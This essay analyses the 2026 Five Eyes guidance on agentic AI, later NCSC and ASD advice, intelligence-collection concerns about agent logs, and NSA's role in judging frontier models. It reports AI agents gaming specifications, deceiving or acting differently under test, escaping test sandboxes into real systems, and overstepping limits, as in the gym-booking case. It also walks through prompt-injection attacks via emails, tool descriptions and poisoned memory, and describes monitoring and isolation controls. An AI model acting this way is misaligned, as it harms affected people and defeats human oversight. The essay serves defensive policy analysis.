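Most of the agencies' earlier advice on AI was about attackers. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which Australia's ASD and five other agencies released on 1 May 2026, also covers harm that AI agents do when nobody is attacking them. The guidance discusses agents built on large language models and is meant for readers in government, industry and critical infrastructure. It sorts the risks into five groups and illustrates each with an invented case.

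| Risk group | What goes wrong | The agencies' case |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs, or an attacker steals its identity | An attacker uses a procurement agent to change contracts and approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is weak, for example because the system checks permissions only at start-up | An attacker gets from a scheduling add-on to customer accounts, billing and refunds |
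| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or obeys a harmful instruction | An agent that installs security updates also deletes the firewall's logs |
| Structure | An error or a malicious instruction spreads between connected agents and tools | Agents pass a vague task back and forth until resources run short, then accept each other's made-up results |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out what caused an action | Several agents together approve a wrong payment, and their scattered logs do not explain why |

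### The procurement agent

The procurement case explains most of the advice on permissions. It goes wrong in stages:

1. A company lets an agent approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To save trouble, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, at installation.
2. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and trust it without checking.
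3. An attacker takes over a tool that the agent uses. The tool itself is low-risk, but whoever controls it can now exploit the agent's permissions.
4. The attacker sends the agent carefully worded requests. The agent changes contracts and approves payments, which an ordinary user could not do, and no alarm goes off.
5. The logs record all of this under the name of a trusted agent, so the entries look normal and discovery comes late.

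Security engineers call this a confused deputy. The deputy is a program that acts for other people using its own permissions, and an attacker "confuses" it into using them for someone who lacks them. The computer scientist Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler, a program that translates code, which had permission to write to a file of billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output under the same file name, and the compiler overwrote the records because the system checked only the compiler's permission.

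AI agents are much easier to confuse because they may act on ordinary sentences in anything they read, whereas Hardy's user had to supply one particular file name. Suppose a clerk may submit invoices but not approve them, while the procurement agent may do both. If the clerk persuades the agent to approve an invoice, the payment system receives a request from an agent with the right to approve. It has no basis for refusing unless the request also identifies who the agent is acting for.

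In the May guidance, the agencies recommended verifying the identity of whoever calls a service. ASD went further that autumn in its security manual for government systems. ASD's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026) recommends limiting each action to what both the user and the agent may do:

effective permissions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions for the task

The symbol ∩ means "whatever is in both lists". The clerk's list contains "submit" and the agent's contains "submit" and "approve", so when the agent works for the clerk, it can only submit. This stops the clerk from approving payments through the agent, but it doesn't stop every attacker. If a manager who can approve payments asks the agent to deal with the day's invoices, both lists contain "approve", and an instruction hidden in an invoice could still trigger a payment.

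### The main controls

The agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity. The agent signs its requests with a private key, and other systems check the signature with the matching public key. The organisation keeps a register of approved agents and refuses any agent or key that isn't on it. Without separate identities, anyone who steals a shared key can pose as any agent that uses it, and investigators can't tell the agents apart in the logs. But signatures wouldn't stop the payments in the procurement case, because the real agent makes them and its signature would be genuine. Attestation, in which an agent proves that it is running unmodified code, has the same limit, because a prompt injection changes what the agent reads without changing its code.

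Least privilege limits the damage more directly. If a procurement agent can draft orders but not edit contracts, an attacker who takes control of it cannot use it to edit contracts. The agencies also recommend that credentials, the keys and tokens that give access to other systems, expire when a job ends. For the most powerful actions, the system should issue credentials only when they are needed. A thief then has little time to use a stolen credential, although an attacker who controls the agent during the job can still use it.

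The system should also check an agent's permissions at every call. In the agencies' customer support case, the system approves broad access when the agent starts and stores that approval. An attacker later takes over the scheduling add-on, and the agent still uses the stored approval to reach customers' accounts. If a central service checked each request separately, an administrator could withdraw the permission and the next request would fail.

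The agencies want a person to approve actions that could do great harm or are hard to reverse, such as resetting a system or deleting important records, before an agent takes them. They specify that the designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, it might treat a fraudulent payment as routine because hidden text had told it to. A person should also review any request to delete logs. Such a review would have stopped the agent in the firewall case.

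Human approval works only if the reviewer has time to consider each request. The agencies acknowledge that agents can act faster than people can monitor them, but give little advice on how many requests one reviewer can handle or what information they need. A manager with 200 requests a day will probably approve most of them unread. For high-stakes actions, the agencies also want several agents to agree before a person decides. This may catch random errors, but agents built on the same model are likely to share its weaknesses.

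The remaining controls limit the damage or help people repair it. Isolation keeps a compromised agent away from other agents and from the logs. Rollback restores an earlier version of the agent or the system, though it can't recall a sent email or a payment that has left the bank. Logging and monitoring let people see what agents did and intervene, but the agencies admit that the records are often long, repetitive and hard to interpret.

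None of the controls the agencies list eliminates prompt injection. They recommend filtering what AI agents read, but say only that this can "partially mitigate" common risks. Most of their advice therefore assumes that some attacks will succeed.

### Ideas from AI safety research

The behaviour group includes several ideas from AI safety research, such as specification gaming, in which a system achieves its stated goal in a way that defeats the purpose. For example, the agencies say that an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might turn off security updates because they require restarts. They also warn that agents may behave differently during a test, misreport their actions to avoid a shutdown, or hide vulnerabilities they have found. The NCSC had left safety testing to others in 2023, but in the 2026 guidance it and its partners ask developers to test for specification gaming and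 to make signs of deception detectable.

ASD and its partners supported these warnings poorly, citing no experiments and listing mainly security frameworks, standards and their own publications as further reading. Researchers had published experiments on deception and test awareness, mostly in artificial settings, so the warnings did have a basis. But a security manager could not learn from the guidance how often such behaviour occurs or which models show it. The firewall case is little help, because the agent there obeys a malicious insider who asks it to "clean up" the logs, and the main problem is that it has too much access.

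Better evidence came within three months. On 24 July, ASD (2026) described a test in which OpenAI gave a benchmark of hacking ability to several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype. To get the solution, the models left their test environment, partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted. They reached the internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use. This looks like specification gaming on a large scale, though OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict hacking.

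Four days later, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems. AISI had run one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs (8%), an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions in total. This rate can't be applied to office agents, because the task called for hacking.

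In August, ASD (2026) summarised a news report about an AI assistant that had altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. ASD connected the incident to the May guidance's warning about specification gaming.

The OpenAI and gym incidents support that warning well, but neither is clear evidence of deception. The technology chief of Britain's NCSC nevertheless warned on 4 August about models that deceive or act without permission, and said that detecting incidents afterwards "will not be enough", according to UK Defence Journal's *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour*.

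The agencies advise giving an agent little freedom at first and using continuous evaluation to decide when to give it more. This advice is harder to follow if agents behave differently under test, because an agent that behaves well only when it recognises an evaluation could be given freedom it should not have. Varying the timing and conditions of the tests, as the agencies recommend, reduces this risk. But they also write that gaps in current methods make reliable validation of agents' security "nearly impossible", so evaluations are a weak basis for deciding when to give an agent more freedom.

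### Low-risk tasks only

The guidance's boldest advice is that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". On the same page, the agencies state that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support "mission-critical capabilities". If that is accurate, many organisations were already using agents in ways the guidance advises against when it was published.

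The rest of the text does not resolve this. The agencies explain how to approve high-stakes actions, though an organisation that followed the rule would never give these to an agent. In their conclusion, they recommend "beginning with" low-risk tasks, which implies moving on to riskier ones. They suggest classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but set no thresholds that would define "low-risk". Read strictly, "non-sensitive" would exclude an assistant that reads a manager's email, one of the most obvious uses of an agent.

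Later publications treated the rule differently. CISA left it out of its announcement of the guidance and mentioned only the advice against broad access. In July ASD used the softer version, telling organisations to begin with lower-risk uses before expanding. But the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), updated in September, keeps the word "only". The difference could matter in court if an agent leaked a customer's data, because the customer's lawyer would quote the "only" from the introduction and the company's lawyer would quote the "beginning with" from the conclusion.

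A strict rule makes sense because the agencies believe that tests and standards for agents are immature, and because a short rule is easier to remember than a long list of controls. But the risk depends on an agent's access as much as on its task. After the gym incident, ASD told individuals to restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, yet booking a gym class is a very low-risk task. The damage came from what the agent could change in the booking system. A better rule would have been to give agents only access whose misuse the user could tolerate.

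### AI security as ordinary cyber security

The agencies also argue that organisations should manage AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks and not as a separate discipline. They reason that "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems" which run on ordinary hardware and software and face many of the same threats. This approach has practical advantages because a company's security team already has a budget, the authority to block a product and a procedure for handling incidents, while a new AI committee might have none of these.

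Less than three weeks later, NSA, a co-author of the earlier guidance, described the problem differently in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). The AI company Anthropic introduced MCP, a widely used set of rules for connecting AI models to tools and data, in November 2024. NSA wrote that agents bring "novel and systemic risks that established cyber defense strategies do not adequately address". It kept the familiar measures, such as authentication and input checks, but considered them insufficient.

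The NSA's examples include both familiar and unfamiliar problems. In one familiar problem, a tool that connected agents to GitHub, a site where programmers store code, received the user's full access to public and private projects, so a malicious tool could copy private code into a public project. Any security team would know how to set the narrower permissions that would have prevented this.

In the second example, researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp tool and to a malicious server. The server showed a harmless description of its own tool at installation, but after the tool's second use it switched to a description that steered the agent into revealing the user's messages. A conventional check for tampered software could miss this attack because it consists of text that influences the model. Some ordinary precautions would still help, such as asking the user to approve any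 change to a tool's description.

The agencies are right about who should run AI security and what to do first, but ordinary security teams don't yet have all the tools or skills they need. The joint guidance itself recommends some methods from AI research, including training agents on simulated attacks and testing models for hidden abilities. NSA's document is better supported than the joint guidance. Its 25 references include demonstrations of the attacks it describes, so readers can check its claims.

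### The leaders' call for speed

On 22 June, seven weeks after the guidance, the cyber security heads of the six agencies issued a much more urgent statement on frontier AI. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," it said. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) called the warning unprecedented.

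The leaders expected AI to shorten the time between the discovery of a flaw and its first use in an attack. They asked company boards to do five things:

- disconnect systems that don't need to be exposed
- install security updates faster
- deal with old systems that no longer receive updates
- tighten control over who can access what
- rehearse for break-ins

They admitted that none of this was new. It is sound advice however fast AI develops, so following it carries little risk.

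The forecast was harder to judge because the leaders published no test results and named no models, so readers had to trust that the agencies knew more than they had published. OpenAI's test soon supported part of the forecast, since the models found and exploited a previously unknown flaw by themselves.

The leaders also urged organisations to use AI in their own defence, arguing that "adversaries are already using AI to move faster". This advice is hard to reconcile with the rule from May. An agent that searches a hospital's network for weaknesses needs access to sensitive systems, and one that fixes those weaknesses needs permission to change the systems, so neither task is low-risk. In the firewall case, the agencies' own example of what can go wrong was an agent that installs updates. The June statement mentions neither agents nor the earlier rule.

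An organisation can follow both pieces of advice if it lets AI analyse and people act. A model might read copies of the logs and suggest repairs for an engineer to make. ASD's (2026) advice on AI in cyber defence is close to this. It insists on human oversight and warns about excessive access and automated actions without safeguards. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that official advice to Australian agencies also put the basics first and placed AI adoption in the medium term. But if attackers exploit flaws within hours, waiting for an engineer is also a risk, and the leaders did not discuss how to weigh it against the risk of a badly behaved agent.

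### Britain's interim advice

The NCSC published a short version of the joint guidance in May. According to the technology news site DIGIT, it advises organisations not to deploy an agent unless they can understand, monitor and contain what it does. This is a useful test, but strictly applied it would rule out many agents, because nobody fully understands how the underlying models reach their decisions.

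After the incidents in July, the NCSC wrote more detailed advice for organisations that give agents a lot of autonomy. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* dates the advice to 20 August and says formal guidance will eventually replace it. The NCSC was now advising organisations that were using agents for far more than low-risk tasks, which was more realistic than expecting them to stop.

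The NCSC's August advice begins with how much autonomy an agent needs. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, describes three levels of human involvement. People can approve each action in advance, watch and step in when necessary, or leave the agent to work without review. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC wants human oversight, named people responsible for the agent, and technical limits that don't depend on the agent's cooperation.

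Written instructions alone are not enough, according to the NCSC, because an important restriction may disappear during a long task. When the task exceeds the amount of text a model can handle at once, the software compresses the earlier part. The NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions and also enforcing them outside the model.

The NCSC's most specific advice concerns sandboxes, closed environments that control what an agent can reach. It describes four levels of network restriction, from unrestricted access to no outside connection and a locally run model. A similar scale for computing hardware ends with separate machines for the agent. Because an agent may find a way out, as OpenAI's models did, the NCSC recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks on them.

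The NCSC also encouraged operators to label their agents' internet traffic so that others can tell where it comes from. This would help the target of a runaway agent find someone to contact. Operators should also be able to stop an agent at once. Ending the program may not be enough, so they need a quick way to cut the agent's network access and its connection to the model.

### Uptake and criticism

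Australia took up the May guidance most clearly. In the September changes to its manual, ASD recommended giving every agent a unique identity and keeping a register of each agent's owner, purpose, credentials, tools and permissions. It also recommended logging agents' actions centrally and giving agents only the tools they need for each task. It advised that agents treat any outside material they retrieve as untrusted, even after filtering, and that nothing in this material be able to override security rules or approval requirements.

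ASD also tightened one existing control. The manual had recommended that AI applications flag risky actions for human approval, with each organisation defining "risky". It now recommends that AI applications require human approval before any sensitive or high-impact action.

These changes turn general advice into numbered controls that assessors can check. Assessors already use the manual for Australian government systems and their cloud suppliers. But ASD helped to write the guidance, so ASD adopting it is not an independent endorsement. None of the September changes limits agents to low-risk tasks, and the tightened control on approval allows agents to carry out high-impact actions once a person agrees.

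Outside the agencies, most of the evidence shows professionals passing on the advice or expecting others to adopt it. Lawyers reacted quickly, and Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI* (2026) told clients to expect growing compliance demands and to keep records of how they had reduced the risks. Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* predicted wider adoption and compared the guidance to Australia's Essential Eight. Forrester had an interest in predicting this, because AEGIS is its own security framework. In Britain, *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them* (2026) passed the NCSC's advice on to members of the ICAEW, a professional body for accountants. None of this is comparable to the European Standard that grew out of the 2023 guidelines,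 although that standard took two years to appear.

Criticism from practitioners was mild and came largely from companies with a commercial interest. Cunningham (2026), in *AI Agents*, a blog post for the security company Darktrace, argued that after approving an agent, organisations still need to understand how it behaves in use. She also said that governance was developing alongside adoption rather than ahead of it. Darktrace sells monitoring products, but the incidents in July and August support her first point. An executive at another supplier told Information Security Buzz that network access deserved as much attention as agents' permissions, a concern the NCSC's August advice largely addressed.

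A more serious weakness is that the joint guidance makes more than 100 recommendations without ranking them. It lists keeping agents from changing their own permissions, which every organisation should do, alongside writing tool descriptions in unpersuasive language. A bank can give a team several months to work through the whole list, but a dental practice that wants an agent to manage appointments needs to know which five recommendations to follow first.

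## How intelligence collection could shape advice on agents

The May 2026 guidance tells organisations to record nearly everything an AI agent does, and five of its six authors are signals intelligence agencies or parts of one. A suspicious reader could connect these facts in four steps:

1. The agencies' intelligence staff gain from access to other people's systems.
2. AI agents hold credentials, prompts, memory and logs that are worth collecting.
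3. The agencies can influence how organisations build and run agents.
4. So the agencies' advice may favour designs that are easier to spy on.

The first three steps establish a motive and an opportunity, which would exist even if all the guidance were sound. Some of these steps are stronger than others.

### Testing the premises

NSA's interest in access is hard to dispute, and it extends to the staff who give advice. Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* describes the agency's cybersecurity directorate as working on both intelligence collection and defence. CISA has no interest in access. NSA's intelligence staff have mostly foreign targets, whereas the guidance mainly addresses domestic organisations. They would gain if designs based on the guidance reached those targets, for example if an American supplier built its agent software around the guidance and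 sold it to a foreign ministry. This is plausible, since large suppliers sell much the same product everywhere.

The strongest premise is that agents hold information foreign intelligence services want. If a trade ministry uses an agent to prepare its negotiators, their prompts show what worries them, the agent's memory holds their agreed positions, its logs list the documents they consulted, and its credentials give access to the ministry's mail. A foreign service would otherwise have to piece this together from many intercepted messages. ASD and its partners acknowledge that agents combine prompts, company data and the keys to other services, and that this makes them "an attractive target for malicious actors".

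An attacker may be able to get this material by sending a single email. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, in which the attacker emails the victim a hidden instruction. When the victim later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, Copilot collects earlier messages and attachments and sends them out of the organisation.

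The length of agents' logs used to give some protection against spies, who needed people to read what they collected. David Imbordino, who heads NSA's cybersecurity directorate, said in September 2026 that "volume has always been a problem" but that AI could get analysts "to the nuggets" faster.

The evidence supports only part of the premise about influence. The agencies' advice does reach contracts, audits and government manuals, but there is no public evidence that intelligence staff shaped this text, which CISA and agencies from five countries had to agree on. The document names no individual drafters and includes no drafting history, so outsiders cannot rule out that possibility.

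The agencies also have a motive to give good advice, because their own governments are starting to use agents and foreign spies would exploit a weak design. NSA had both this motive and an interest in collecting intelligence when it worked on DES, and it weakened the key while helping to strengthen the tables. Readers therefore cannot tell from motive alone which way the advice leans. The agencies could influence the advice through a planted flaw, an omission, a choice of emphasis, or a channel that sends them information, and readers can look for each of these in the text.

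### A planted flaw

A planted flaw would be a recommended control that fails in a way only its designer knows about. Dual_EC_DRBG could hide one because its output looked the same whether or not anybody held the secret number. The May guidance consists of plain-English instructions, with no algorithm, constants or code, and a competent engineer can test most of the controls. For example, the agencies want credentials to expire when a job ends. An engineer can copy a credential during a trial job and check whether it still works after the job finishes.

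Several of the recommendations would make spying harder. The agencies want agents to connect to each other using mutual TLS, in which both ends prove their identity and encrypt what they send, so a wiretap would reveal little. They also recommend short-lived credentials, which give a spy less time to use a stolen one.

The agencies mistakenly write that mutual TLS ensures "non-repudiation", meaning that a sender cannot later deny having sent a message. The two ends share the keys that protect the messages, so either could have forged the record. A separate signature on each command would solve this, and the agencies recommend signed commands elsewhere in the document. The mistake gives a spy no obvious advantage, and anyone who knows TLS can spot it.

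The encryption or products that an organisation uses to follow the advice could still be flawed. The guidance mostly leaves the choice of both to other documents, so disputes over encryption standards matter for agents too.

### The emphasis on monitoring

The agencies put a lot of weight on watching agents. Their 14 recommendations on monitoring and auditing cover users' prompts, tool calls, the agent's use of memory and its "internal reasoning". They also ask for comprehensive logs, but they don't specify in any of the 14 how long to keep these records or who may read them.

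Defenders have good reasons to want such records. In the agencies' procurement case, investigators would need the requests the agent received and the tools it called to find out when the attacker took over. The text a model writes while working through a task may also show whether it misunderstood its owner or followed a planted instruction. But an outsider who obtained these records would learn what the agent's users wanted and why, often in their own words.

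The central service that the agencies recommend for checking permissions also gathers valuable data in one place. It handles every request, so its records show who is working on what. An intruder who controlled the service could also approve their own requests.

The agencies did not invent this arrangement, which is a standard part of "zero trust", the practice of checking every request even inside an organisation's own network. The guidance refers readers to a 2020 description of zero trust by NIST, a civilian agency.

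### The Windows crash reports

Spies have used diagnostic data before. In December 2013 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported, citing internal NSA documents, that the agency was collecting the error reports that Windows computers sent to Microsoft. Schneier (2017), in *NSA Collects MS Windows Error Information*, quotes the passage at length. The method had four steps:

1. Tailored Access Operations, NSA's hacking unit, chose a target and entered an identifier for the target's computer, such as its internet address, in a database.
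2. When Windows crashed on that computer, a message asked the user to report the problem to Microsoft.
3. The report crossed the internet, where XKeyscore, an NSA system for searching intercepted traffic, apparently picked it out. The database alerted the analysts.
4. The analysts learned what was wrong with the computer, and so which security holes they might use to plant spyware.

An internal presentation called this a "neat way" to gain "passive access", which means reading what a computer sends without interfering with it. Much of the data was sent unencrypted. In TechRadar's *Windows crash reports grant easy access to hackers and spies*, Alex Watson of the security company Websense said a crash report would give an attacker "a blueprint" of the target's network.

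It is unclear how much NSA gained. *Der Spiegel* thought the method had little practical importance against individual targets. Schneier asked whether a large collection of reports could also reveal flaws that nobody had found yet, which NSA would have less reason than Microsoft to get fixed. A former Microsoft employee replied that the reports were very helpful for finding such flaws, but this does not show that NSA used the reports that way. NSA would not answer *Der Spiegel*'s specific questions about its hacking, according to WILL's *Report Details NSA’s Alleged High-Tech Tricks For Snaring Data*.

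Microsoft collected the reports to repair Windows, and nothing in the 2013 coverage suggests that the NSA influenced their design. An intelligence agency can therefore benefit from diagnostic data without biasing anyone's advice. This weakens the suspicion about the May guidance, because the agencies would not need to slant it to benefit from agents' logs. It also means that the logs need protection even if the agencies wrote the guidance honestly.

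Microsoft solved the problem by encrypting crash reports, which the former employee says it has done since Windows 8 or 10. Encryption in transit would protect agents' logs less, and these can contain people's work as well as the state of their software. Many organisations send logs to an outside monitoring company, where an intruder could steal them or a government could order the company to hand them over.

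### A channel to the agencies

Advice could also lead readers to send information to the agencies directly. The May guidance asks security staff and researchers to work with major AI developers and "government organisations" to compile information about threats. It also recommends sharing intelligence with trusted partners and following a collaboration playbook from CISA, the only one of the agencies that does not spy. It recommends no other agency's procedure. This is a modest channel, since the guidance does not ask for anyone's logs, make reporting compulsory or seek access to the central permission service.

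Sharing can be very useful. Suppose a scheduling tool sends one strange request to an agent at each of ten companies. Each company sees a glitch, but an agency that hears from all ten can recognise that the tool is compromised and warn the tool's other customers. Agencies that also intercept foreign hackers' communications may know who is responsible. For this purpose, the companies need to send only the tool's digital fingerprint and the suspicious request, with private details removed. The agencies should have said in the guidance that this is enough, because a worried company might otherwise send whole logs.

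### What the guidance leaves out

The guidance is long enough for its gaps to be informative.

| Subject | What the May 2026 guidance contains |
|---|---|
| Tampering with logs | Isolate agents so that they cannot write to logs; have a person review requests to delete them |
| Who may read the logs | Nothing specific |
| How long to keep logs | No limit, only advice to store them efficiently "without losing critical information" |
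| Data minimisation (collecting no more data than necessary) | Nothing on logs or personal data, though limits on permissions reduce what an agent can reach |
| Privacy | "Privacy breaches", in a list of possible harms |
| Governments' powers to demand data | Nothing |
| The authors' own spying | Nothing; the attackers are mostly unspecified "malicious actors" |

The agencies' advice does much more to protect logs from tampering than from unwanted readers. A company could follow their specific advice on logging and still keep ten years of its employees' prompts where fifty people can read them.

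An omission deserves suspicion if the missing advice matters, the agencies could have known to include it, and leaving it out helps intelligence collection. The lack of advice on limiting logs meets all three conditions. Limits matter because, as the agencies point out, pooled data attracts attackers. The agencies could have known to recommend limits because the NCSC's 2023 guidelines had attached a privacy condition to recording prompts. Leaving limits out helps intelligence collection because large logs with no deletion date are useful to anyone who can get hold of them.

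OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes free advice on software security, had also identified the problem. It released a guide to data security for generative AI on 17 March 2026, six weeks before the agencies' guidance. OWASP (2026) says the guide covers data from training sets to prompts and outputs. OWASP's *GenAI Data Security Initiative* lists 21 risks, including "Excessive Telemetry & Monitoring Leakage". Telemetry is the data a system sends out about its own operation.

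This test can identify a suspicious omission but not the reason for it, and there are several innocent explanations. The agencies were writing about security for security staff, who often leave privacy to lawyers. Privacy law differs between the five countries, so a single retention period might not have suited all of them. Six agencies had to approve the text, and the easiest way to settle a disagreement over a paragraph is to delete it. Six weeks was probably also too short to take account of OWASP's new guide.

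Civilian drafters left out similar advice. The European Standard that grew out of the 2023 guidelines lacks the NCSC's privacy condition. The May guidance also has gaps with no obvious intelligence value. For example, it gives little attention to agents that persuade people to approve something harmful. In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, an attacker corrupts the memory that an agent relies on. The agent then tells a finance officer that a payment is safe because it has verified the "policy requirements", and the officer approves a fraudulent payment. This gap is serious because the guidance relies so heavily on human approval, but it helps ordinary thieves at least as much as spies.

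These explanations are more likely than deliberate bias, but they do not fully excuse the omission. The guidance could have included a sentence advising organisations to keep only the records they need and to restrict who can read them. That advice would have been compatible with privacy law in all five countries, and there was room for it, since the guidance covers persuasive wording in tool descriptions.

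The omission of spying by the agencies that wrote the guidance is less surprising, because no intelligence agency is likely to list itself as a threat. The omission also does little harm where a control works against any attacker. For example, neither NSA nor a thief can use an expired credential. Legal demands are different because a company that receives a valid order hands over its logs without any security control having failed. The company can protect its users only if it does not have the data or cannot decrypt it, and the guidance does not discuss either option for logs.

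### Advice from authors who do not spy

OWASP has no intelligence mission, which makes its advice a useful comparison. It published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* on 9 December 2025, nearly five months before the agencies' guidance, and OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, connect most of the ten risks to real incidents or demonstrated attacks. The agencies cover at least seven of them directly:

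- hijacked goals
- misused tools
- abuse of identities and privileges
- compromised outside components
- insecure messages between agents
- cascading failures
- rogue agents

OWASP asks for at least as much logging as the agencies do. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads its work on agents, tells defenders to "log everything with provenance", that is, with a record of where each item came from. In a longer catalogue of threats, OWASP lists insufficient logging as a separate threat and calls for cryptographically signed logs that nobody can change. In one of its scenarios, an attacker manipulates a financial system's records so that unauthorised payments leave no usable trace.

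MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, gives similar advice in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. An ATLAS entry reproduced by Prompt Risk DB recommends logging an agent's intermediate steps, data access, tool use and identity.

Agencies that spy are therefore not alone in emphasising logs. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the documents were not written independently. National cyber agencies reviewed OWASP's list, and a NIST researcher, Apostol Vassilev, sat on its expert review board. Sotiropoulos, who names Britain's NCSC among the organisations consulted, also wrote the implementation guide for DSIT's code of practice. The May guidance recommends both that guide and OWASP's list as further reading.

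Still, the agencies were a small part of a large group. OWASP also consulted Airbus, the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, JPMorgan and Microsoft, and some of these have reason to fear foreign spies. If the advice were biased towards intelligence collection, all of them would have had to miss or accept the bias. A simpler explanation is that people who investigate break-ins want plenty of records, whoever employs them. If so, agreement among security experts supports the advice to keep logs but is little evidence that the advice sets the right limits on them.

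OWASP does better by also treating monitoring data as a source of risk. According to Versa Networks' *The New OWASP GenAI Top 10 and Why Network Security Matters*, OWASP's 2026 list for language models includes logs, telemetry and records of a model's reasoning among the places where confidential data can leak. The agencies tell organisations to collect much of the same material but give no comparable warning.

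NIST's own work is harder to compare because NIST and its testing unit, CAISI, began work on agent identity and security in early 2026 by asking for public comments rather than recommending controls. The law also requires NIST to consult NSA on its standards, so even finished NIST advice would not be a fully independent check.

Civil liberties groups are further removed from the agencies. In *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, Guariglia (2026) gave EFF's views to a congressional subcommittee in June and argued that people's privacy used to depend partly on the cost of watching them, a protection that AI is removing. A language model could infer that someone attends a particular mosque from their visits to its website, their social media activity and their phone's location. An agent that runs a person's calendar and messages could hold much of this information in one place.

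EFF asked Congress for less collection of Americans' personal data, enforceable limits on government spying and meaningful oversight by judges. These proposals concern what governments may do with data, which a company cannot control by configuring its agents well. They would do little to protect foreigners, who are the main targets of signals intelligence. EFF has opposed NSA surveillance for decades and is not neutral, but for the same reason it is likely to raise points that the agencies would leave out.

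### What readers can check for themselves

No test of an agent can show whether the authors know of a stronger defence and kept quiet about it. But an organisation can find out for itself whether its agents' records are exposed. It can:

- put an invented name in a test prompt and search for that name in the logs, the backups and any outside supplier's system
- repeat the search after the date on which the records should have disappeared
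- watch the network during the test to see where the agent and its monitoring tools send data
- try to open the logs from an account that should not have access

The organisation can also work out how much a break-in would expose. If an agent handles 500 tasks a day and it keeps full logs for three years, an intruder could read about 547,500 tasks. With a limit of 30 days, the number falls to 15,000. A short limit can hamper investigations, because companies often discover attacks late and need old records. A sensible compromise is to keep a brief record of which agent acted, for whom and with which tool for several years, and to delete the prompts and reasoning after a few weeks unless there has been an incident.

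Finally, the organisation should ask who holds the keys to its encrypted logs. If only the organisation has them, a monitoring company that receives a government order can't hand over readable logs. But the company also can't search the logs for signs of an attack, so the organisation has to do that itself or decide which records to let the company read.

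## NSA as judge of frontier models from June 2026

AI companies can ignore NSA's advice on agents, but the agency also has a formal role in judging their models. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, makes the NSA director responsible for deciding which AI models are dangerously good at hacking. A model that crosses a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", which the government hopes to examine before almost anyone else outside the company.

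The order was largely a response to Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April but withheld from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days with each model. Trump rejected that draft for fear of stifling innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, reportedly stopped opposing the order once the period was cut to 30 days.

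### The text of the order

Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for AI models' hacking abilities. A benchmark is a set of tasks used to score and compare models. A task here might be to find a flaw in a program and write code that exploits it. The agencies had to consult NIST, the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy at the White House.

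NSA is probably the strongest of the three agencies in practice. The Brennan Center writes that the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead on AI risks, and that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. NSA lost leaders in a political purge in 2025 but largely escaped the deep cuts. CISA was the natural counterweight to NSA because it has expertise in computer security and collects no signals intelligence.

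After describing the benchmark and the threshold, the order adds that "such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA", in consultation with other officials. This sentence is badly drafted and, read literally, has the director choose the threshold. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, takes it to mean that the director makes the final decision on each model. Senator Budd's office, in a letter (2026), takes it to mean that the director decides when to share results with developers and researchers. Most commentators agree with Hickok, and the order makes little sense unless somebody rules on individual models.

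Under the next part of section 3, the agencies were to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could ask whether a model under development was covered. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", organisations that get it ahead of the public. The developer and the government choose these partners together, to protect critical infrastructure. The order sets no period between release to the partners and release to the public.

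| Step | Who decides | Can the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Building the classified benchmark | Treasury, NSA and CISA | It has no say |
| Designating a covered frontier model | The NSA director, after consulting others | No |
| Up to 30 days of government access | The developer | Yes |
| Choosing trusted partners | The developer and the government | Yes |
| Release to the public | The developer | The order requires no permission |

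Designation does not require the developer's consent, and NSA can test any model that it can buy or download. The agency needs the developer's help to test an unreleased model, so a company that stays out of the framework can postpone a ruling until release. Designation by itself imposes no duties. It identifies the models that the government wants to see early and that CISA should, where appropriate, help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use.

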